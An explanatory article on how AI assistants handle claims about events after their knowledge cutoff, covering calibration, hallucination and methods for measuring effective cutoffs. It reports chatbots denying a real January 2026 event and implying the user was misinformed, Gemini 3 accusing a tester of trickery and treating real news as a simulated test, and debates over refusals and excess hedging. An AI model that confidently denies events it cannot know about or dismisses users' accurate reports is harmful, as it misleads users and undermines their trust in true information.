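# How AI assistants should separate what they know from guesses about recent events

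## Why an assistant can sound sure about things it cannot know

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a conversational program that runs on a language model, a statistical system that generates text piece by piece. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from training text that ends at some date. People use the assistant for months or years after that date, and they ask about elections, prices and laws that have changed since. The assistant answers in the same fluent prose whether its training text covered a matter thoroughly, covered an earlier state of it, or never covered it. Developers therefore try to make assistants indicate which claims are established, which may be out of date, and which are guesses.

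### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Developers train AI assistants in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, calls the result a base model. A base model only continues documents, but it can serve as a crude assistant because the most likely continuation of a transcript that opens with a user's request is a reply. In the second stage, post-training, developers use such transcripts to adjust the model's parameters so that helpful and accurate replies become more probable and poor ones less so.

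OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that pre-training supplies no labels marking statements as true or false. The model learns patterns. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern from which to work out a stranger's birthday. The research paper behind the article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), argues that generating valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. From this it derives that a base model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which the same model would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. For arbitrary facts, the paper recovers an earlier result that the error rate should be no lower than the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a base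 model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The bound applies to base models that fit their training text well, but not to a model that always answers "I don't know." Events after the training text ends are a harder case than the birthday that appears once, because the text contains no reports of them but thousands of reports of similar events. A model trained on those reports can write a convincing account of an election it has no information about.

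A system prompt is text that a developer puts before a conversation to instruct the model. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the company's web and mobile apps use one to give Claude up-to-date information, such as the current date, at the start of every conversation. These prompts do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software calls the model, so developers who use the API and want the model to have the date should supply it.

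The system prompt can also assign a character, such as a tax adviser, a ship's captain or a brand mascot. The character, role or expertise in which an assistant speaks is its persona. The helpful, even-tempered voice it uses when nobody has assigned a role is also a persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for this default persona in three openly available models. The researchers used system prompts to put each model into 275 roles and recorded its activations, the numbers a network computes as it produces text. The roles differed most along a direction that ran from bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant was close to the consultants' end. The researchers concluded that post-training steers a model towards this region but "only loosely tethers" it there.

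Marks and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete this explanation is. In one result they discuss, a model trained to use archaic bird names went on to state that the United States has 38 states, as though it were speaking in the nineteenth century. They think the bird names made a nineteenth-century speaker more probable, and the model adopted that speaker's beliefs about the world as well. A model that takes on a persona can therefore also take on that persona's sense of the current date, and perhaps its degree of confidence.

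### The cutoff and the missing clock

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training text contains nothing, or too little to rely on. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page for users, explains that responses do not include later events unless the model has tools such as web search. The stated cutoff is the date that the developer publishes or the model reports. The effective cutoff is the date after which the model's answers stop being reliable when tested. It can vary by subject, because training text on some subjects becomes sparse earlier than on others. A post-cutoff claim is a claim about something that happened, or may have happened, after the knowledge cutoff.

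To recognise a question about events after its training cutoff, a model needs an estimate of today's date, but a trained model has no internal clock. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested which year models treat as the present. They first gave models the fragment "In [year] there" and noted the year at which "is" or "will" became more likely than "was" as the next word. Across 13 base models, that year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training text. They also asked models directly what year it was. Before post-training, the answers of a small open model called OLMo2-1B varied with the wording of the question. After training on example conversations, it always answered 2023, the most frequent year in those conversations. When the researchers moved every year in the conversations forward by 200, the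 model's answer changed to 2223.

A model without a date in its prompt may answer as if its training text ended recently. If a user asks who currently holds an office, the model can name whoever held it when the text ended and give no warning, because under that assumption nothing has had time to change.

Putting the date in the system prompt partly fixes this. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested 351 years, from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B trained on such prompts stated the assigned year correctly in 94.6% of cases, but its verb tense shifted to match in only 1.7%. The gap was smaller in some newer models, though even the best of them, which always stated the right year, matched the tense to it for only 53.3% of the years. Most of the years tested are decades away from any date an assistant would encounter in use, so these figures probably overstate the problem for a model a year or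 two past its cutoff. Still, they show that a model repeating the date is weak evidence that the rest of its output takes the date into account.

For example, in November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and it kept giving the year as 2024, the last year in its pre-training data. Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* reports that he offered news articles, images and search screenshots as proof, and that its replies accused him of trickery. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model accepted the date once it had access to live information. Both outlets describe the same test by one researcher.

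Search did not completely remove the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes the reasoning that Gemini 3 Pro displayed before answering one user's queries in early 2026. In one case, the prompt gave the date as 12 February 2026, and Gemini treated this as further evidence that the search results were simulated and the exchange was a test. Elsewhere, it classed real news as satire or "alternate reality". Its final answers were still nearly always reasonable. A few queries from one user cannot establish a rate, but they show an assistant stating a recent fact without reservation after treating it as fiction in its reasoning.

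### Words for error and doubt

A hallucination is a plausible false or baseless statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of their paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers differ on whether a hedged error counts as a hallucination. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, include every factually incorrect output, then sort the errors by whether the model had the right information and how certain it was. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use the word only for confident errors and treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis. The narrower usage suits recent events better, because readers can check a guess about last month if it is labelled, but have no reason to if it looks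 like a report.

A flag is any wording that marks a claim as uncertain, possibly outdated or speculative, such as "The fee was £40 when my training data ended; it may have gone up." The most common kind is the hedge, a word such as "probably" or "possibly". An assistant abstains when it declines to answer because it doesn't know, as in "I don't know who won." Models vary widely in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while the older o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong. The two models answered almost the same share correctly, 22% and 24% respectively.

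A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about seventy of every hundred claims it labels "70% sure" are true. It is faithful if the confidence its words convey matches the confidence measured from its behaviour, for example by asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answer changes. If a model writes "possibly 1961" and gives other years on half of the repeat runs, its wording is faithful even if 1961 is wrong.

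*MetaFaith* (2025) puts faithfulness into a formula. For a response with N assertions,

F = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|,

where decisiveness is how firmly the wording puts an assertion, confidence is how firmly the model holds to it, and both run from 0 to 1. Its example is the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961", which contains two assertions. Suppose that readers take "possibly" to mean 0.5 and that the model gives 1961 on every repeat run, a confidence of 1. If the first assertion matches exactly, the score is 1 − (0 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75: the wording expressed more doubt than the model's own behaviour warranted. A score of 0.5 is the baseline for wording that bears no relation to confidence, according to *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026).

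Faithfulness does not require truth. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time, in flat declaratives, scores perfectly.

A well-calibrated model can still hedge in the wrong places. Yona and colleagues give the case of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't use its confidence to tell which answers to trust. Suppose it gives six correct answers about events long before its cutoff and invents four about last month. A uniform 60% is too low for the correct answers and too high for the inventions. Average confidence can conceal a worse problem. If the model gave the six correct answers at 40% and the four inventions at 90%, its mean confidence would still be 60%, equal to its accuracy, even though it was more confident in the inventions. Checking accuracy at each confidence level would expose this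 second model but not the first.

### Three errors that pull against each other

An assistant answering questions about the recent past can invent what happened, such as who won a final played after its training cutoff. If a real event is missing from its training text, it can wrongly tell a user that the event did not happen. It can also hedge on well-known facts, for example by warning that Paris may no longer be the capital of France.

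The obvious fix for each of these failures makes another worse. Telling an assistant to treat unfamiliar events as unreal will prevent some inventions, but it will also produce more exchanges like Karpathy's. Telling it to accept whatever the user reports prevents denials, but can lead it to elaborate on a hoax. Hedging every sentence avoids both problems, but then readers can't use the hedges to tell which claims are doubtful.

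Yona and colleagues estimated how many correct answers a model loses when it withholds answers to avoid errors. The loss depends on AUROC, the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Published values for realistic factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of questions wrong. Cutting its errors to 5% by abstention meant withholding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%. Flagging uncertain answers avoids this loss because the reader still receives them. A flag can apply to one date or one line of code and leave the rest of the answer unchanged, which is how Yona and colleagues respond to the objection that users prefer decisive answers and read constant hedging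 as incompetence.

Those figures come from questions about facts in general. Questions about recent events might be easier, because they often contain a date that the model can compare with its cutoff. But the model could also learn to hedge based on the date alone, whether or not it knows the answer. Base models seldom express doubt, so they have to learn how to word it largely from examples in post-training. Yona and colleagues warn that a model may learn to sound uncertain without tracking what it knows, through rules such as hedging whenever a rare name appears. Fixed examples also teach false doubt when they give "I don't know" as the answer to a question the model can answer.

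Uncertainty flags that follow what a model knows can look identical to flags that follow style. The difference shows when an event's date is a poor guide to whether the model knows about it. For example, the model can recall a heavily reported event from the last weeks before its cutoff but not an obscure one from 1987. A model whose flags follow knowledge would flag only the 1987 event, while one whose flags follow style would flag only the recent one. Evidence is needed to establish which pattern present assistants show and whether prompts and training can change it.

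## Deciding what the assistant should say about each kind of claim

To make flags useful, a developer has to decide which claims should carry one. That depends only partly on the date of the event. A fact may also have changed since the training text ended, the model may have learned it poorly, or the assistant may not be asserting it at all, as when it writes a character's dialogue in a story. The table sorts claims into six kinds by these factors. The example replies come from an imaginary assistant with a knowledge cutoff of September 2024.

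| Kind of claim | What the assistant should do | Example reply |
|---|---|---|
| A stable fact | State it with no flag | "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." |
| A fact that was true at the cutoff and may have changed | Give the fact with its date and mention that it may have changed | "Nicolás Maduro was president of Venezuela as of September 2024. That may have changed." |
| A user's report of a post-cutoff event | Neither confirm nor deny it from memory; search if possible | "I have no record of that, but it would be later than my training data, so I can't tell whether it happened." |
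| A detail the model half recalls | State the part it recalls well and flag the detail | "The bridge opened in the 1930s. I think it was 1934, but check the year." |
| An inference or forecast the user asked for | Give it, label it and name its basis | "My guess is that rents there will keep rising. I'm going by figures up to mid-2024." |
| A statement inside fiction | Leave it unflagged unless the user asks whether it is true | "'The government fell last night,' said the captain, folding his newspaper." |

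One answer often contains several kinds of claim. A reply about the Bank of England might give the year it was founded, its current interest rate and the likely direction of the next change. The assistant can state the year without qualification, but it should say what date the rate is from and label the forecast as a prediction.

Any fact about the present may have changed, so whether the assistant should treat one as stable depends on how quickly such facts change and how long ago its training text ended. If one in four heads of government leaves office each year, about 30% of the names a model learned would be wrong fifteen months after the cutoff. The same calculation for capital cities gives a figure close to zero, because countries rarely move them. The assistant should also consider how much harm a mistake could do. It should flag a 2% chance that the advice on a drug interaction has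 changed, but probably not a 2% chance that a pub now closes earlier.

A detail the assistant only half remembers and a fact that may have changed need different wording because the reader has to check them in different places. An old reference book can confirm the year a bridge opened, but only a current source can confirm who is president. If the assistant is unsure of the year but warns that its information about the bridge "may be out of date", the reader may look for recent news about the bridge and never check the year.

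The assistant should keep labeling a forecast as a forecast while the conversation depends on it. If the assistant guesses that rents will rise and the user then asks for a household budget, the budget should still describe the increase as an assumption.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that is useful for fiction. The document, which Anthropic published on 21 January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. Its honesty rules cover sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. They exempt performative assertions, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, such as lines in a role-play or arguments in a persuasive essay the user has requested. Anthropic reasons similarly about tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, because the context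 makes the framework clear and the user can always ask about that separately.

The exemption therefore depends on what the user understands. Someone reading a sea story knows the captain is not reporting news. But a customer who consults an assistant playing a tax adviser expects the tax rates to be real, so the assistant should flag them as it would without the role.

### Four replies on 3 January 2026

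A user's report of a recent event is probably the hardest of the six kinds to handle. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, WIRED asked four AI products about the invasion and capture, treating both as fact. It used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, because most people use those, and added Perplexity, an AI search service that advertises real-time answers. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces part of WIRED's report.

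ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It said there had been no invasion or capture and that Maduro was still in power. It then suggested that sensational headlines and social media misinformation had led the user to confuse real events with misleading accounts of them. Perplexity also rejected the premise and said any sensational claims the user had seen probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude replied that it had no record of the event, then searched for it. Gemini reported the capture.

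ChatGPT's reply broke the rule for three kinds of claim. It denied an event from after its training cutoff, though it had no information about it. It named an officeholder in the present tense without giving a date. It also guessed at how the user had gone wrong, without being asked and without labeling the guess.

Perplexity's reply is slightly better because it dated one of its claims, that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), a commentary from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, criticises the reply for implying that someone had misled the user, but calls it technically accurate because of the date. Even that seems generous, since the reply also stated, without a date, that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture.

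Claude's first sentence follows the rule, and searching was the right next step. Gemini's reply is sound if it drew on current sources, since the capture was hours old and no training text could have covered it. But an assistant that agreed with whatever the question assumed would have sounded just as well informed, so a tester has to ask about invented events as well as real ones to see whether the assistant is checking or just agreeing.

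"I have no record of this" is a claim about the model's information, and it was true. "That didn't happen" is a claim about Venezuela, and nothing in the training text could support it. A missing record counts against an event only if the record would probably exist had the event happened. In terms of probability,

odds given the missing record = prior odds × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen).

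The version of ChatGPT that WIRED used had a cutoff of September 2024, according to CJR. Its training text would contain no report of US forces capturing Maduro in January 2026, whether or not they did. The probability of finding no report is 1 in both cases, so the missing report doesn't change the odds that the capture happened. If a user claims instead that US forces captured Maduro in 2015, the probability of finding no report if the claim were true is close to zero, because thousands of articles would have covered it. The lack of reports therefore makes the claim very unlikely, and the assistant can reasonably answer that it didn't happen.

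A model might still doubt the report because such captures are rare. Suppose it puts the chance of one in the fifteen months after its cutoff at 1 in 1,000. The question is evidence too, since people are much more likely to ask about a president's capture if one has happened. If a real capture makes the question 200 times as likely, the probability rises to about 17%. If it makes the question only 10 times as likely, because rumours and hoaxes prompt the same question, the probability is about 1%. These figures are made up, but a model working from memory has no good way to tell which is closer to the truth, so it should search or say that it cannot tell whether the capture happened.

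Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that pure language models are inevitably stuck in the past and unreliable when faced with something new. That explains why ChatGPT lacked the news, but not why it denied the event. Claude also runs on a model whose training text ended before the event, and Marcus notes that neither Claude nor Google's product mishandled the question. A Slashdot commenter wrote that nobody would have complained if the chatbots had said they didn't know about recent events.

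WIRED's test covered one question on one morning, so it does not show which product is most reliable in general. ChatGPT searched and answered correctly when the Tow Center asked it the same question two days later. CJR attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

The denials also left users who had read accurate reports that morning with advice to distrust them. CJR warns that such replies could persuade people that someone has manipulated them, when the only false information is the chatbot's own. The problem can also outlast the first hours of a story. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, published on the blog In That Howling Infinite in April 2026, describes a long argument with ChatGPT over Maduro's fall. It is a single anecdote, but it suggests a rule for the second turn of a conversation. A user who repeats the claim or supplies a source has given the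 assistant no reason to deny it more firmly, so the assistant should check the source or continue on the stated assumption that the report is true.

### How much caution is useful

An assistant can also err by believing everything the user reports. Many pictures of Maduro's capture were fake, even though the capture did happen. In EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, fact-checkers ran viral photographs through a watermark detector and found that Google's AI tools had produced some of them. PolitiFact describes an image of soldiers in fatigues escorting Maduro, which an X user said he had made with AI. The agents escorting Maduro in authentic images were not wearing fatigues.

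A user's message can mix several claims, and evidence for one does not confirm the others. Suppose a user describes the picture of the soldiers and asks which unit they belonged to. If the assistant found news of the capture and then accepted the rest of the message, it would name a unit for soldiers who never existed. It should instead confirm the capture, say that it can't confirm the picture, and not name a unit.

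Chatbots seem to have become less willing to decline questions they cannot answer. In July 2024, in the hour after President Biden announced he was withdrawing from the election, testers asked popular chatbots whether he had dropped out. Almost all said no or declined to answer, according to Benton Institute's *A week of nonstop breaking political news stumps AI chatbots*. A tally of correct answers would count both responses as failures, but declining left users free to look elsewhere instead of giving them a false belief.

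Popular Information's *What happens when you trust AI for news* cites later figures from NewsGuard, a company that monitors online misinformation. Chatbots gave no response to 31% of its prompts in August 2024 and to none a year later. Part of that drop may be progress, because an assistant that can search has less reason to decline. But if the chatbots had no reliable information for some of the prompts, they answered those too. Popular Information argues that chatbots increasingly make things up instead of admitting that they don't know.

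Developers also have reasons to limit caveats. Anthropic does not want Claude to help in a "hedge-everything, refuse-if-in-doubt way", and asks it to treat users as intelligent adults. It also worries about what a model learns from a blanket rule, such as always recommending professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics. If Claude learned to follow that rule even when it did the user no good, it might generalise that protecting itself from blame matters more than the person it is talking to.

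A rule that the assistant must always mention its cutoff could have the same effect. The model might learn that warnings are for avoiding blame, and then attach them to sensitive subjects instead of to the claims it has the least information about. Anthropic presents the general idea as its current understanding, without experimental evidence, and applying it to cutoff warnings is more speculative.

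Commercial pressure also encourages developers to cut caveats. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-5.3 Instant model on 3 March 2026, it announced fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and said the changes reflected user feedback. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives no figures on whether the remaining caveats were the useful ones. A developer could satisfy most complaints about caveats by removing them from stable facts, where they don't help the reader. If it cuts every kind of caveat at the same rate, it will also remove useful ones, such as the date attached to an answer about who is president.

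### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants the models behind its products to behave. In the version of 27 October 2025, the rule of thumb is that the assistant should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The reasoning behind the table is similar. A caveat about a stable fact wouldn't affect what the user does, but a caveat about who is president might well lead someone writing to that president to check the name first.

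OpenAI's update to the document on 18 August 2026 clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's release notes. WIRED's question shows why false and unsupported premises need separate treatment. Its premise was true, but nothing in ChatGPT's training text supported it. An assistant should correct a premise it knows to be false, and say it can't confirm one it merely lacks evidence for.

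Anthropic asks Claude to acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and to convey exactly as much confidence as it has. It considers being deliberately vague to avoid controversy or placate someone a breach of honesty, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". Claude would have broken this rule if it had found solid reports of the capture and still answered that accounts of events in Venezuela vary. Anthropic also rules out creating a false impression through technically true statements, so adding "as of late 2025" does not excuse a reply that leaves the user believing nothing has happened.

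Both companies present these documents as aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls OpenAI's document a "north star" that the company is still bringing its models closer to, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match its constitution.

OpenAI's rule of thumb concerns how flagging uncertainty affects the user, so a needless hedge mainly wastes the user's attention. Under Anthropic's wording, a needless hedge is also a small failure of honesty, because it conveys less confidence than Claude has.

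OpenAI and Anthropic also give different weight to the duty to express uncertainty. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the spec gave "Do not lie" user-level authority but made "Express uncertainty" only a guideline. The order OpenAI published that September ranks guidelines lowest, below instructions from the user, the developer and OpenAI itself. Anthropic treats calibration as part of honesty, and wants honesty to work almost like a hard constraint, its term for a line that Claude must never cross.

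The difference matters when a user asks for answers without hedges. Under the ranking in OpenAI's document, a user's instruction overrides a guideline, so the assistant could drop "that may have changed" from its answer about the president. Anthropic lets companies that build on Claude change its name and personality or restrict its subjects, but they can't have it give false information that could deceive users. Giving a name without a date would come close to doing that if someone else had since taken office. An assistant can usually meet both standards by including the date in its answer. "Maduro, as of September 2024" is short enough for a user who dislikes caveats, and it still shows how old the information is.

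## Finding where the model's knowledge really ends

An answer dated "as of September 2024" helps the reader only if the model's information runs to September 2024. A stated cutoff is usually the date of the latest text the developer collected. It doesn't show how much of that text covered the final months, how much was already old, or which subjects it left out. The effective cutoff is often earlier than the stated one, and a developer has to measure it.

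The date matters even when a question doesn't mention a recent event. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 µg/dL of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model relied on outdated, less protective US standards. It gave no sign that its information might be old, although the EU had adopted 15 µg/dL as a limit in February 2024.

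### Thin months and old copies

People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so training text that ends in June contains years of writing about older events but only a few weeks of writing about May. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examines a database of facts that researchers extracted from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which has a stated cutoff of 1 June 2024. The database held 232 death dates from 2024. Their number fell steeply over the year, to fewer than 20 in June and afterwards.

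Recently collected text can also be old. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff". For each source in the training text, it is the date of the version that the model matches most closely. The paper gives the example of someone seeking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, when the model's version of the tax code dates from 2022.

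To find the best match, they measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)),

where the N tokens are the words and word fragments of the text. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a copy of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. The month with the lowest average perplexity was the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

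Models trained on a collection called the Pile best matched Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. RedPajama's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from mid-2019. The researchers searched that text and found that over 80% of its Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. Many came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose new releases contain a lot of old material. Software meant to remove duplicates had also missed copies that differed only slightly, in one case only by spaces.

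Coverage also varies by subject. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which merged many local units into others. When asked about the absorbed units with no date in the prompt, 12 of the models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time. But the paper warns that an old answer doesn't prove a model never learned of the reform, because naming the reform in the question can bring out the new answer. A tester therefore needs a plain question to see what an ordinary user will get, and one that names the reform to help show whether the model has the information at all.

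*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found that accuracy varied more from decade to decade in health and history than in chemistry or films. Decades are too coarse to locate a cutoff, but the result is another reason not to assume the same cutoff for every subject.

### Asking the model for its own cutoff

A model's answer about its cutoff may come from its prompt. In *gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the user dmarkin reported that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024 and would not confirm later facts. The model cited a built-in system prompt, which the user said was present even in API requests. Someone who replied had reproduced the behaviour and pointed out that the documentation gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025. Another user could get news up to June 2025 without a web search. If these users' accounts are right, the prompt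 led the model to treat about fourteen months of its training text as past its cutoff.

Openly available models can have the same problem. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) reports that the templates that format conversations for Llama, Mistral, gpt-oss and other models include a fixed line stating a knowledge cutoff. A Llama model that gives its cutoff as December 2023 may be copying that line.

Other misreported cutoffs probably come from the training text. Pęzik and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states. September 2021 was the cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, so gpt-oss may be repeating what people wrote about that earlier model. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates (Every Major Model Fact-Checked, June 2026)*, an unofficial compilation by Yesilyurt (2026), reports that the maintainers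 of the Qwen models warn users not to rely on self-reported cutoffs.

### Testing the model on dated news

LLMLagBench estimates a model's cutoff from its answers to questions about past news, so it also works on models whose training text and internal probabilities are secret. Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the stories into roughly 8,400 candidate questions. The researchers checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713, about seven for each week.

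The questions had to be ones that nobody could have answered before the news broke, such as "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" A question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 was rejected because the holiday falls on the same day every year.

Each model received the questions with an instruction not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compared the replies with reference answers and gave 0 for no overlap, 1 for a partial match and 2 for a full match. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human raters (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83).

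The researchers put each model's scores in date order and looked for breaks with an algorithm called PELT. It divides the sequence into stretches and represents each stretch by its average score. More stretches always fit the scores better, so the algorithm charges a penalty for every break. In a common form, it minimises

Σ (score − average of its stretch)² + penalty × number of breaks.

The algorithm keeps a break only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty, so it can ignore a single bad week and still find several breaks if a model's knowledge fades in stages. PELT stands for Pruned Exact Linear Time. The algorithm saves time by pruning, or discarding, positions that can't be part of the best solution.

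The table gives results for seven models. The last column is the share of questions after the final break that the model declined or evaded.

| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own report | Breaks found | Declined after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | 99% |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
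| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |

GPT-4o's three dates agree. For gpt-oss-120b, the break comes ten months before the stated cutoff. The model still attempts about two-thirds of the questions after it, scoring 0.19 out of 2 on average. A wrong date in its prompt would do more harm than one in GPT-4o's, because gpt-oss-120b rarely declines to answer on its own.

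Pęzik and colleagues' public leaderboard shows similar gaps for newer models. GPT-5 averaged 1.86 on events from May 2024, 0.91 on those from July and 0.51 on those from September, the last month before its stated cutoff. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 1.5 for December 2024 to 0.21 for March 2025. According to Yesilyurt, Anthropic gives that model a reliable knowledge date of May 2025 and a training data date of August 2025, but the model's scores on these questions suggest that even the May date is too late.

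Early breaks like Claude Sonnet 4's may mark separate phases of training, as Pęzik and colleagues suggest. But at least eleven models from nine developers have a break dated 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same two weeks. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the developers may have drawn on the same web archives. Running several models on the same questions helps a tester spot breaks that the models share.

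The dates also show only where a model's knowledge of English-language news ends, because all eleven news outlets used for the questions are British or American. Just over half of the questions come from two of them, *The Independent* and the *Daily Mail*. A model's knowledge of Polish politics might end earlier, and the researchers plan a version based on Polish news.

Different methods can also give different dates for one model. Llama 3.1 8B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, but LLMLagBench finds a break in the chat version's performance at March 2023. For the base model, van Adrichem and colleagues got April 2023 from the tense of its verbs and May 2019 from the perplexity method. They count the 2019 date as an error of more than four years. It is wrong as an estimate of where the training text ends, but it may correctly show which version of Wikipedia the model absorbed best. A developer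 who wants to know how recent the model's answers are should rely on LLMLagBench's news questions.

### Lucky answers and hidden knowledge

A correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff doesn't prove that the model knew about it. Pęzik and colleagues tested a Polish model, a further-trained version of Mistral Small 3.2, on 252 questions about such events, and it got full marks on 20 of them (7.9%). Some questions are easy to guess. One asked who won a tennis semi-final and named both players, so a random guess would be right half the time. The scoring model can also make mistakes. For example, it might accept "George Foreman is still alive as of 2025" as a correct answer to a question about the date of his death. The algorithm still found the break in the scores, because 81% of the answers scored 0.

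Refusals cause the opposite error. A model trained to decline questions about events after a declared date will score lower from that date on, even if it learned about later events. LLMLagBench therefore records refusals alongside scores. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 47% of questions about the period between its two breaks, which falls almost entirely before its stated cutoff, so its lower score for those months could reflect caution as well as missing knowledge.

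*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a possible case of hidden knowledge. GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and answered that there was no public record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When a system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, the model answered that they had met in San Francisco on 15 November. The researchers caution that in October news reports were already discussing a visit, so the model could have guessed the date.

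Prompts can also make a model look better informed than it is. Paleka and colleagues note that the Claude app's system prompt reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. A tester should therefore remove any news from the prompt and run the questions twice, first allowing "I don't know" and then asking for a best guess. If accuracy after the break rises well above chance in the second run, the model had declined some questions in the first run that it could answer.

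### Choosing a date from the results

Suppose a model's stated cutoff is August 2025, and a developer asks it 50 questions about unpredictable news from each month of that year.

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 50 | 40 | 41 | 39 | 40 | 33 | 21 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 78% | 80% | 66% | 42% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 8% |

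With no break, the squared distances of the monthly counts from their average add up to 2,512. The best single break, after May, cuts this to 262, and a second break after June would cut it to 70. With a penalty of 300 per break, the totals for zero, one and two breaks are 2,512, 562 and 670, so the algorithm selects the single break after May.

The developer shouldn't treat the end of May as exact. With n questions and an accuracy of p, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For May, that is 13 percentage points either way, so the model's true accuracy could be from 53% to 79%. The model might know May nearly as well as April, or its accuracy might already have fallen substantially. June is clearly worse, at no more than 56%. A cautious developer would put April 2025 in the prompt, four months before the stated cutoff.

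With the earlier date in the prompt, the model may attach needless warnings to its 33 correct answers about May. But with August in the prompt, it would have no reason to flag its answers about June, July and August, and it got only 36 of those 150 questions right.

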